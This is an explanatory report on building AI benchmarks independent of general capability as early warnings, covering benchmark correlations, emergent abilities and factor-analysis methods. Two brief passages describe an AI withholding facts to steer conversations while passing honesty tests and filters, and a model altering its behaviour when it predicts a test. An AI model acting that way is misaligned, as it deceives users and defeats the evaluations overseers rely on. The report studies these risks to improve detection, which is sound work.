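# Designing AI evaluations independent of general capability as early warnings of new kinds of ability

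## The general capability factor and what an early warning must do

AI developers and outside researchers measure what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for scoring the answers. One benchmark may contain graduate-level science questions, another bugs to repair in real software, and another a board game. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on nearly all of them, so a single number per model predicts most of its scores. That number is useful for ranking models, but a test whose results it predicts adds little information for anyone trying to notice a new kind of ability. Some researchers have therefore proposed tests whose results the number does not predict, hoping that scores on these tests would change before scores on others when a model arrives that differs in kind from its predecessors.

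### Three models, three benchmarks

Suppose three models take three benchmarks, each marked out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Model B | 40 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Model C | 60 | 70 | 35 | 55 |
| Average | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |

In this score table, each row is a model, each column is a benchmark, and the cells hold the scores. A correlation measures how closely two columns move together, from 1 (perfect agreement) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (perfect opposition). A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. Mathematics and coding put the three models in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Planning reverses the order of B and C, so its rank correlation with either of the others is 0.5.

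The general factor is the statistical dimension that explains most of the variation in such a table. Real analyses estimate it with weights and curves, but this example uses each model's average. Model B's average is 45, five points above the average for the whole table. The planning column averages 30, so B's general level predicts a planning score of 35. B scored 45, so its residual, the part of the score that the general factor does not predict, is +10. Model C's residual on planning is −10, and no residual in the other two columns exceeds 5.

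Either B plans better than its general level suggests, or it scored well by chance. Reliability is the share of a test's score variance that would repeat if someone ran the test again, and without it a residual is only noise. Reliability also matters when a test appears unrelated to general capability. If A, B and C had scored 20, 50 and 20 on planning, those scores would have had a correlation of exactly zero with the other two columns, but random scores would also have zero correlation on average. An orthogonal test is therefore one whose *reliable* scores are nearly uncorrelated with the general factor among current models.

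### How much one factor explains

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces this pattern to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively, and proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, to account for it. In people, *g* typically explains 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer also distinguishes two easily confused readings of *g*, as a statistical regularity and as a single capacity that causes the scores to rise together. A table of scores can establish the regularity but can't show whether a single capacity causes it.

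The research group Epoch AI keeps a public table of AI models' benchmark scores, currently covering 59 benchmarks and 264 models, and uses it to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI is a headline score, meaning a composite index or widely quoted result by which people rank models. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test. Most cells in such score tables are empty, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab could fill only 6% of the cells in a similar table for *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026).

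Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI measured the agreement between benchmarks in *Benchmark scores are well correlated, even across domains* (January 2026). Across 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common, they found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. (One passage of their analysis reverses these last two figures, but the summary in Epoch AI's newsletter confirms the order given here.) Model rankings on a coding benchmark therefore predict rankings on a mathematics benchmark nearly as well as they predict rankings on another coding benchmark.

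Part of this agreement comes from the wide range of release dates. A task-length benchmark run by the evaluation group METR covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and, as Epoch AI points out, models that far apart will rank alike on almost any test. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so their rankings can differ more. Five shared models are also a small sample for a correlation. For early warning, the comparisons that matter are between models released close together, because the question is whether the next model differs in kind from its competitors.

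Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, estimated how much of the general capability factor reflects release date. The analysis used a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot and covered the 96 model configurations (a model at one effort setting) with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79, and the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that factor. When Zhu subtracted the date trend from every benchmark and fitted the factor again, its share fell to 59.6%. The interval for that fall is −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points, so removing the trend may have made no difference. Even on the central estimate, one factor still dominates after the adjustment. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), with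 156 models and ten benchmarks, also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the total variance. These percentages depend on which models and benchmarks are included, and are not strictly comparable with each other or with the human figures.

It is still unclear why one factor explains so much. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities that each need their own work, and scores rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers invest in them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The essay finds a hint of the contingent world in a second, barely significant dimension.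 Models high on this dimension do well on agentic tasks, where a model acts over many steps, and relatively badly on vision and the hardest mathematics. The essay calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

What an orthogonal test could find depends on which of these worlds we are in. In a purely deep world it would find little, because a new ability would arrive together with a higher general score. In a contingent world orthogonal tests should be easy to build, but many of their alarms would mean only that some company had bought training data for a new area. The tests would be useful somewhere between these two worlds, where an ability can appear without a rise in the general factor and still carry over to many tasks.

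### What a test can see of a qualitative change

People use "qualitative change" for at least three different events.

The most familiar sign of a new ability is a score that rises above the floor, the lowest region of a test's scale, where models score near zero or at chance (25% on a four-option exam) and the test cannot tell them apart. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the small models. A test can detect this change directly, but not anything that happens earlier. A model may improve a good deal without its score leaving the floor, in which case the ability only appears sudden because of how the test measures it. A test on which every model scores zero is not orthogonal to general capability either, because its scores don't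 vary and their correlation with any other measure is therefore undefined.

A change may also appear as a new dimension in the score table, when benchmarks that used to rank models alike begin to disagree in a consistent way. Krakauer reports a possible example from four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The leading dimension explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It explained only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The four-axis index has a related difficulty. Its four skills predicted held-out scores much better than a single index did, but repeated runs produced the same four skills only after the analysts added assumptions about how human groups and successive models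 should rank.

A new dimension shows up only after several models differ along it. The first model with a new ability can therefore produce only a residual, which at first looks the same as a lucky run or a test that happens to suit one company's training.

In the strictest sense, a new kind of ability means a new internal mechanism. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) asks for evidence such as "new internal models of computation", and separates emergent capability, which language models have shown, from emergent intelligence, which it argues they have not. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a challenge to most of the field, which has relied on accuracy curves. Scores alone cannot show a new mechanism, because two models can reach the same score in different ways. A score can even jump when the underlying model is the same. This can happen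 because of more effort on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, memory or further training, or because of a change to the harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, remembers and may do during a test.

We can therefore define a qualitative change modestly, as the arrival of an ability that current models lack and that their general capability factor does not predict. Tests can provide evidence of such a change, but claims about its mechanism require looking inside the model.

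### What a warning has to do

Companies already use "early warning" in a narrower sense. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's plan for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold". The threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the company next runs its tests. At that level, the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. This kind of warning tracks a model's progress along a scale that has already been defined. It still shows that a warning must come early enough to cover the wait until the next round of tests and leave some time to act.

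A warning of a new kind of ability has to come before headline scores move. Its lead time is the time between the warning and the date when the change shows in headline scores or in use. An indicator can track an event closely and still have no lead time, as *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) shows for very small language models. The paper's method predicted when a known ability would appear, with a lead time of about 15% of training. The ordinary training curves, which record the model's prediction error, could be used to tell which runs would gain the ability sooner, but they gave no advance warning. The paper therefore recommends that anyone claiming an early warning report lead time as well as correlation and set the criteria beforehand. It does not establish that the method works on frontier models, the most capable ones of the day.

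Lead time is harder to measure fairly when the headline measure is a composite that includes the early-warning test. For example, Epoch AI built EBR-bench, in which a model plays a long board game repeatedly, and lists it as an input to the ECI. A jump on EBR-bench therefore raises the index it is supposed to predict. A fair comparison would first remove EBR-bench from the index.

An early warning must also raise few false alarms, meaning alarms that no qualitative change follows, because people stop acting on a system that produces many. The indicator in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* raised none in 33 training runs arranged so that the ability would not appear, while a cruder version failed in all ten runs of one such type. But if the 33 runs count as independent, zero alarms is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. A laboratory can do dozens of small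 training runs to narrow that estimate, but the rate is harder to measure on frontier models because only a few appear at a time.

Finally, the ability has to matter. A model might become reliably good at a letter puzzle, independently of its other abilities, without this warranting a warning. One way to meet this requirement is a precursor test, which measures a component thought necessary for a later, more consequential ability. EBR-bench has a rationale of this sort. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that a model that improves through repeated attempts could gain abilities beyond those its developer measured before release. When the essay appeared in August 2026, models had shown little if any such learning on the benchmark's game, and Epoch described the benchmark as a way to recognise such an ability "should one emerge".

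These demands are in tension. The easiest way to show that a test matters is to show that it predicts performance on valuable work, but Zhu found that benchmarks of valuable work also follow the general factor. A plain average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in them. Anyone proposing a test that is orthogonal to the general factor today therefore has to argue that it matters before there is much evidence that it does.

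### Lun Wang's argument

Lun Wang, a researcher who had just left Google DeepMind, made the case for such tests in a blog post of May 2026. He argued that AI evaluation is reactive because people build tests for abilities and failures they have already seen. In passages quoted in Gizmodo's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Warns Benchmarks Won't Save Us*, he says that most benchmarks and safety tests assume the next model is "a stronger version of the current one". If it turns out to be a different kind of thing, he says, the evaluation system "breaks silently", which means the tests would go on returning normal-looking scores.

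Wang's example is a model that learns to withhold facts to steer a conversation towards outcomes that its training happened to reward. It never states a falsehood, so it passes honesty benchmarks, which check whether statements are true. A safety filter that reads one answer at a time also flags nothing.

He recommends evaluations that evolve along with the models, and two of his suggestions bear directly on the score table. He proposes looking for abilities orthogonal to existing measures and watching for shifts in the correlations between evaluations, since he thinks tests that used to agree may stop agreeing when something new arrives.

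The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy in its current form. Correlations between benchmarks shift only after several models have changed, so the warning will often come late, and they can show only what an existing benchmark already picks up. In his own example, if no benchmark in the table measures omission, the correlations are unlikely to reveal it. Orthogonal tests could give earlier warning, but somebody has to write the test for omission before any model is known to do it. That requires deciding in advance what to watch for, and the record of past surprises is the main evidence on whether anyone can.

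## What past capability surprises show about what to watch

Between 2020 and 2022, language models gained several new abilities. The papers that announced these abilities also reported the scores of earlier or smaller models, which show how much an attentive tester could have known beforehand.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), at least ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. Until then, researchers who wanted a language model to do a new task well usually fine-tuned it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead used few-shot learning, which means putting examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt without changing the parameters.

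"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen existing datasets and on some new tasks that were unlikely to be in its training data. The sharpest result was in arithmetic. GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit additions right, while the next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got less than 10%. Memorised answers can't explain much of this, since only 17 of 2,000 test problems appeared in the training data.

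Existing tests had shown early signs of the ability. GPT-2, the 2019 predecessor of GPT-3, could already pick up a task from its prompt, but badly. It scored 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of reading comprehension in conversation, where it was more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned systems. GPT-3 scored 85 on CoQA. Brown and colleagues had thought that learning from the prompt might improve smoothly as models grew, because a language model's loss, the error in its predictions of the next piece of text, had fallen smoothly with size.

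The general direction was foreseeable, but the trend did not predict results on particular tasks. As models grew, accuracy on three-digit addition jumped, unscrambling words mostly improved smoothly, and spelling a reversed word forwards stayed near zero even for the largest model. The most informative measure was probably the difference between a model's scores with and without examples, which often widened with size. This difference measures the new ability to learn from examples more directly than either score does. But Brown and colleagues computed it for a series of smaller models trained for the same paper, so it came too late to warn anyone about GPT-3.

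### Reasoning in steps

The next surprise came from prompting existing models in a new way. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the models eight worked examples that included the intermediate reasoning as well as the answer. The models then wrote out their own reasoning before answering. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems:

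| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Anyone who tested Google's PaLM models in the usual way would have seen scores on word problems rise from 4.9% for the smallest model to 17.9% for the largest, and concluded that progress was slow. The largest model could already score three times as high if prompted to write out its reasoning. Wei and colleagues tested what produced this gain using LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion parameters. Its score rose from 6.5% to 14.3% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The score stayed at about 6% when the model gave its reasoning after the answer, and also when it wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning,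 so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

There were earlier signs of this ability too. Researchers had been training models to write out rationales since 2017, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model to check its answers had reached 55% on GSM8K. PaLM raised that record only to 56.9%, but it was a general-purpose model that had seen just eight examples. Anyone following the benchmark's best score would have noticed little change.

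*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* describes a still earlier sign. In a 2021 experiment, researchers fine-tuned models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" while adding eight-digit numbers, and this helped models with as few as 40 million parameters. With prompting alone, written reasoning began to help on word problems at 68 billion parameters, about 1,700 times as many. Addition is a much narrower task than solving word problems, and the small models needed special training, but the benefit of writing out steps was measurable in models far smaller than prompting required.

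### The abrupt rises collected in 2022

The same paper gathers many other cases in which scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose once the models were large enough. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On TruthfulQA, whose authors chose questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong, the smaller versions of DeepMind's Gopher scored at chance and the largest scored more than 20 percentage points higher.

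The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 could not beat chance on it when given one example. Brown and colleagues suggested that the cause might be GPT-3's architecture or training objective, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Their explanation was a sensible reason to think more scale might not help, but two years later PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3, rose above chance when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

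For six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* also reports the loss on the correct answer, which falls as the model assigns that answer more probability. The loss was already falling in small models whose scores were still at chance. A tester could therefore have seen improvement while the score was flat, but the paper found no way to use the loss to predict when the score would rise.

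Model size was also an unreliable guide to ability. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 did not. The paper suggests that better training data and differences in architecture may explain this, but nobody ran the expensive experiments needed to separate their effects.

### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an exact-match test gives credit only when every token in the answer is right. If an answer has 10 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it earns credit with probability *p*¹⁰.

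| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

On a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts the exact-match score from 11% to 60%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2 to 0.5. If per-token accuracy improves smoothly as models grow, the exact-match score will stay low for a long time and then climb steeply.

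The top row also shows why a score of zero can hide progress. A model that gets half its tokens right will get about one full answer in 1,024 right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. A tester would need roughly 10,000 questions to expect ten correct answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked both effects on arithmetic with four models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted the edits needed to correct each answer, instead of requiring an exact match, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept exact match but generated many more problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. In the published claims about BIG-Bench, they found that more than 92% of the abrupt rises occurred under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The multiple-choice rule gives full credit if the model ranks the right option highest and none otherwise.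 When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which uses the probability the model assigned to each option, its abrupt rises disappeared. That result answers the 2022 paper's objection that a lack of partial credit could not explain rises on classification tasks.

Their explanation fits multi-digit arithmetic well, even though, as they acknowledge, real errors are not independent. It also supports scoring parts of answers and recording probabilities. But a smooth curve drawn through four models after the fact is weaker evidence than a forecast. Exact-match scores also often measure what people care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Partial scores and probabilities are more useful for early warning, but anyone deciding what a model can be trusted with may still need exact-match scores.

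### Surprises that the metric does not explain

Chain-of-thought prompting is the clearest exception. The two GSM8K columns use the same models, questions and scoring rule, so the metric can't account for the gap between them, though it may account for the steepness within each. The effect also changes direction with model size. Every LaMDA and GPT-3 model with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse with chain-of-thought prompting than without it, and stretching or compressing the score scale can't change which of two scores is higher.

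The Word in Context case remains undecided because Schaeffer and colleagues had no PaLM answers to rescore. They could only query the GPT models and reuse stored LaMDA outputs.

Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a study by Du and colleagues that plotted abilities against each model's training loss instead of its size. They found that some abilities appeared at a threshold in the loss, even when measured with continuous metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also mentions evidence of abrupt rises under continuous metrics. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presented both the original claim and the reply.

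Another criticism is more relevant to choosing what to test. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also reports Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the supposed new abilities come from a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. *Large Language Models and Emergence* adds another possible cause, instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow directions. If this is right, many of the surprises of 2022 were the 2020 surprise, learning from examples, showing up on one benchmark after another. Testers would then have done better to track how much models gained from examples than to write a separate test for every task they might learn.

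*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds across different metrics, test subsets and prompts, and if there is evidence of a mechanism. These are good checks on whether something new has happened inside a model, but they would be a poor filter for early warnings. Chain-of-thought reasoning would have failed the prompt check because it depended entirely on the prompt, yet developers later built on it in reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

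### Predicting the jumps from ordinary benchmarks

The strongest argument against building special tests is that ordinary benchmarks may already provide early warning of new abilities. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) summarised the scores of 77 openly available models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. It used principal components, which are weighted combinations of the benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. The first component, close to an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance. A second, emphasising mathematics and coding, and a third, emphasising programming, brought the total to about 97%.

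The observational scaling law predicts performance on a new task by taking a weighted sum of a model's three component scores and passing it through an S-shaped curve. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom and steep in the middle, so a steady rise in the components can look like a sudden jump in ability on the task. The law is called observational because it relies on scores of existing models and does not require training new ones.

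Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves on 47 models that had used no more training compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and held out the 30 that had used more. They chose four tasks from the 2022 list: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Many of the small models had already nearly mastered the arithmetic, so for those two tasks they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that level and removed GSM8K from the predictors. The curves predicted the rise on all four tasks, even though the models used for fitting did poorly on them.

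They measured error as the mean squared difference between predicted and actual accuracy. Across a range of cut-offs between weak and strong models, the three components gave much lower total error than training compute or model size in seven of eight set-ups. They published their fitted equations in May 2024 and tested them in September on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions for the four tasks held up. Those for GSM8K without written reasoning were somewhat inaccurate, though still better than predictions from compute.

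The same method worked for two harder cases. It used models that scored at least 10 percentage points lower than GPT-4 to predict how well GPT-4 would do on two collections of agentic tasks, and it used weak models to predict how much chain-of-thought prompting would help strong ones. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) still uses this approach, forecasting how useful models will be to social scientists from the first component of general benchmarks.

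This is good evidence that some supposedly unpredictable abilities were predictable, but it is less clear that the general factor alone predicted them. Ruan and colleagues got their most reliable results with three components, and their equations for GSM8K show what the smaller two contribute. The weight on the first component is nearly the same for answers without reasoning (2.69) as for answers with it (2.56). The weight on the second rises from 1.55 to 4.64, and on the third from −0.36 to 4.21. In these equations, a higher general score does not make a model benefit more from reasoning, at least on the curve's log-odds scale. Models that are strong in general knowledge and coding get the extra benefit.

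*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that, on a public leaderboard of open models, the highest attainable value of the first component rises clearly with training compute, while the limits for the second and third barely change. Within a single model family, however, Ruan and colleagues found that the smaller components rise with compute, though less consistently. If the leaderboard pattern holds more widely, a shift in the smaller components is more likely to come from a change in data or training method than from more compute.

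### What would escape the prediction

The method needs at least a few models that score above the floor. Only a few of the fitted models beat chance on Persian questions, which widened the range of uncertainty. When Ruan and colleagues used a newer, harder set of benchmarks, they left out those on which no open model had made real progress, and they had to include stronger models in the fit for two of the remaining three. If every model scores zero, many curves fit equally well, and it is impossible to tell from the data where scores will begin to rise.

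To be forecast accurately, an ability also has to resemble something the benchmarks test. The least accurate forecast among the 2022 tasks was for converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, and Ruan and colleagues suspect that their eight benchmarks did not cover the skills involved. The agent forecasts have a similar weakness. When the researchers held out a larger share of the stronger models on one of the two collections, the method somewhat underestimated those models' performance.

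A change in how developers train or run models poses a larger problem. Ruan and colleagues mention fine-tuning and heavy computation when answering as needing further study, and the reasoning models that followed a few months later relied on both. Ruan and colleagues' data already included a small example in Microsoft's Phi models, which trained partly on text written by other models. The Phi models began to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting at a lower level of capability than other families, and then improved more slowly.

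Finally, the exercise began with a list of abilities people had already noticed. By 2024 dozens of models could subtract three-digit numbers, so the equations could forecast which future models would do it well. In 2019 there were too few models to fit the equations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) credits the method with better predictions than compute-based laws, which seems right for tasks with a scoring record. It therefore makes sense to use these forecasts where they work and reserve orthogonal tests for abilities they are likely to miss.

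### Criteria for choosing a target

We can derive four criteria from this history. An ability is a good target if it is absent or weak in current models, a known change in training could plausibly produce it, its arrival would have serious consequences, and a test can measure it above the floor.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls tasks that models cannot yet do "prime candidates for future emergence". Those tasks are a reasonable place to start, but in 2022 they already included dozens from BIG-Bench, and we can't tell how important an ability is from the fact that models lack it.

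Requiring a known change in training shortens the list of abilities to watch and focuses attention on what benchmark forecasts handle worst. The requirement should be easy to meet, because the experts' explanation for Word in Context turned out to be wrong. An ability should qualify if developers are working on a training method that would reward it, even if nobody can show that the method will succeed or that current methods must fail.

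A test can measure above the floor even when a model lacks the complete ability, as long as the model has parts of it. In the ten-token example, the model that gets half its tokens right almost never completes an answer, yet its progress to 60% or 70% per token is easy to see. A test can detect partial ability by giving credit for steps, recording probabilities, or comparing performance with and without help. If every such measure is still at zero, the target may be worth revisiting later, but it can't provide a warning now.

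Self-modelling, a model's ability to predict its own behaviour and limits, easily meets the measurement criterion, because a tester can compare each prediction with what the model then does. A weak form has existed for years. The 2022 list includes an experiment in which a model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was right, which beat the standard alternative only at the largest size, 52 billion parameters. Developers could train for this ability by rewarding accurate predictions. It would matter because a model that can predict its failures can ask for help, and one that can predict its behaviour in detail might also change it when it predicts a test. The main doubt is whether the ability is distinct from general capability, since a generally better model may predict its own answers better simply because more of them are right.

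Long-horizon planning has obvious consequences, and training on long tasks with a reward at the end could plausibly produce it. As a broad category, though, it meets the first criterion poorly. Models already carry out tasks with many steps, and Ruan and colleagues could predict scores on such tasks from ordinary benchmarks, especially coding. As with exact match, small improvements on each step can also produce a large increase in the overall score. A model that completes each step with probability 0.99 will finish a task of 100 independent steps 37% of the time, while one at 0.995 will finish 61% of the time without planning any better. A useful target would have to be narrower, such as choosing between plans before acting or abandoning a plan that has stopped working, and those decisions would have to be scored separately from their execution.

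Learning from experience, meaning getting better at a task over repeated attempts, fits the criteria best of the three. Models showed little sign of it on Epoch AI's EBR-bench in August 2026, and it could take a model beyond the abilities its developer had tested. A developer could encourage it by training models to keep and use notes from earlier attempts, or by updating their parameters after release. It could be measured as the difference between a model's scores on its first and later attempts, just as GPT-3's gain from examples in the prompt was a difference between two scores. The game or task must be easy enough for the first attempt to score above the minimum.

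## Estimating the general factor and removing it from scores

Whether learning from experience, or any other target, is distinct from general capability depends on how we estimate general capability. Analysts put the scores on a suitable scale, deal with missing scores, fit a factor, decide whether one factor is enough, and subtract the scores the factor predicts. Each step involves a choice, and several of these choices can change the first factor's share of the variance by 15 percentage points or more.

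### Transforming the scores

Percentages bunch up at both ends of the scale. A model that goes from 5% to 10% on a test has doubled its number of right answers, while one that goes from 50% to 55% has added a tenth, yet both have gained five points. The usual remedy is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

On the logit scale, a score of 50% becomes 0 and a score of 5% becomes −2.94. A rise from 5% to 10% is an increase of 0.75, while a rise from 50% to 55% is an increase of only 0.20.

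Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns uses ln((*p* − *c*) / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's score and *c* is the score expected from guessing. With four options, a score of 30% becomes −2.64, compared with −0.85 under the uncorrected logit, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because 30% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

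A score at or below chance has no logit, and neither does a zero on any test. Analysts sometimes add half a right answer and half a wrong one before taking the logit, but then a model with no right answers gets −5.3 on a test of 100 questions and −7.6 on a test of 1,000. That gap comes only from the length of the test, so it is safer to leave such scores out. Epoch AI has a related rule for its indices of single domains such as mathematics, which include a model only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in the domain.

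After the transformation, analysts usually standardise each benchmark to mean zero and variance one, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores do not dominate.

Applying a logit transformation to scores can change how large the general factor appears. In Kearns's data, raw scores produced one dominant factor with 72% of the variance that the tests share, while logits produced two large factors with 41% and 37%. In Zhu's table, a logit transformation raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. The two tables differ in their models, their tests and the correction for guessing, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the opposite results. Anyone who claims that a test is independent of the general factor should check the claim both with and without the transformation.

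### Empty cells and near-duplicate models

The most cautious way to deal with empty cells is to keep only the models that have every score. Zhu did this, which reduced 548 configurations to 96. Adding an image-understanding benchmark would have left at most 66. Krakauer had 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, and the first component explained 90% of the variance in their scores. This approach invents no data, but it favours models popular enough that someone has run every benchmark on them. Newly released models, which are the ones an early warning is about, usually have only a few scores.

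Estimating missing scores lets an analyst keep more models in the dataset. For its component analysis, Epoch AI took models with at least eight scores and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight. The method assumes that similar models would have scored alike on the missing test, so if a model has an unusual ability, the estimated score will hide it. An analyst can reasonably use estimated scores to find the general factor, but should never interpret the residual of an estimated score.

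Near-duplicates also distort the table. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 open models, many of them slight variants of others. They removed redundant models by clustering, then dropped those with similar names and the same number of parameters, which left 591. Looser rules that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models gave much the same results. Duplicates mattered more in Zhu's table, where keeping one configuration per model left 89 rows and raised the first factor's share to 90.2%. Duplicates can also mislead anyone reading an alarm, because five effort settings of one model all doing well on a new test provide little more evidence than one.

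### Three ways to fit the factor

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. If *z*₁ to *z*ₚ are a model's standardised scores on *p* benchmarks, its score on the first component is

*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₚ*z*ₚ

with the weights chosen to make the variance of this sum as large as possible, subject to their squares adding up to 1. The variance of a component is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of all the components add up to *p*, so a component's share of the total variance is its eigenvalue divided by the number of benchmarks. In Zhu's table of twelve benchmarks the first eigenvalue was 9.53, which gives 79.4%.

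A component draws on everything in the scores, including measurement error and whatever is peculiar to one benchmark. The common-factor model separates these from what the benchmarks share. With a single factor, a model's score on benchmark *j* is

*z*ⱼ = λⱼ*g* + *e*ⱼ

where *g* is the model's general factor, λⱼ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly its scores follow *g*) and *e*ⱼ is the remainder. When *g* and *z*ⱼ both have a variance of one, the factor accounts for λⱼ² of the benchmark's variance. The correlation between two benchmarks should then be the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. With more factors, each contributes its own term.

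In this model, an orthogonal test has a loading near zero and high reliability. The model alone can't establish that reliability is high, because *e*ⱼ mixes repeatable differences with noise. For example, if a benchmark has a loading of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.95, the general factor accounts for 81% of its variance and noise for 5%, which leaves 14% that is repeatable but unrelated to *g*.

Both methods work best on a full table. The ECI uses a third model, which needs only the cells that exist. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original version:

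score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *a* is the steepness of the benchmark's curve, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, the inverse of the logit. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units below it should score about 5%.

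Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared errors plus a mild penalty on extreme values. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. The equation doesn't fix the scale, because adding the same amount to every *C* and *D* leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. They therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published ECI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version also uses Bayesian modelling, which gives a range of plausible values for each estimate.

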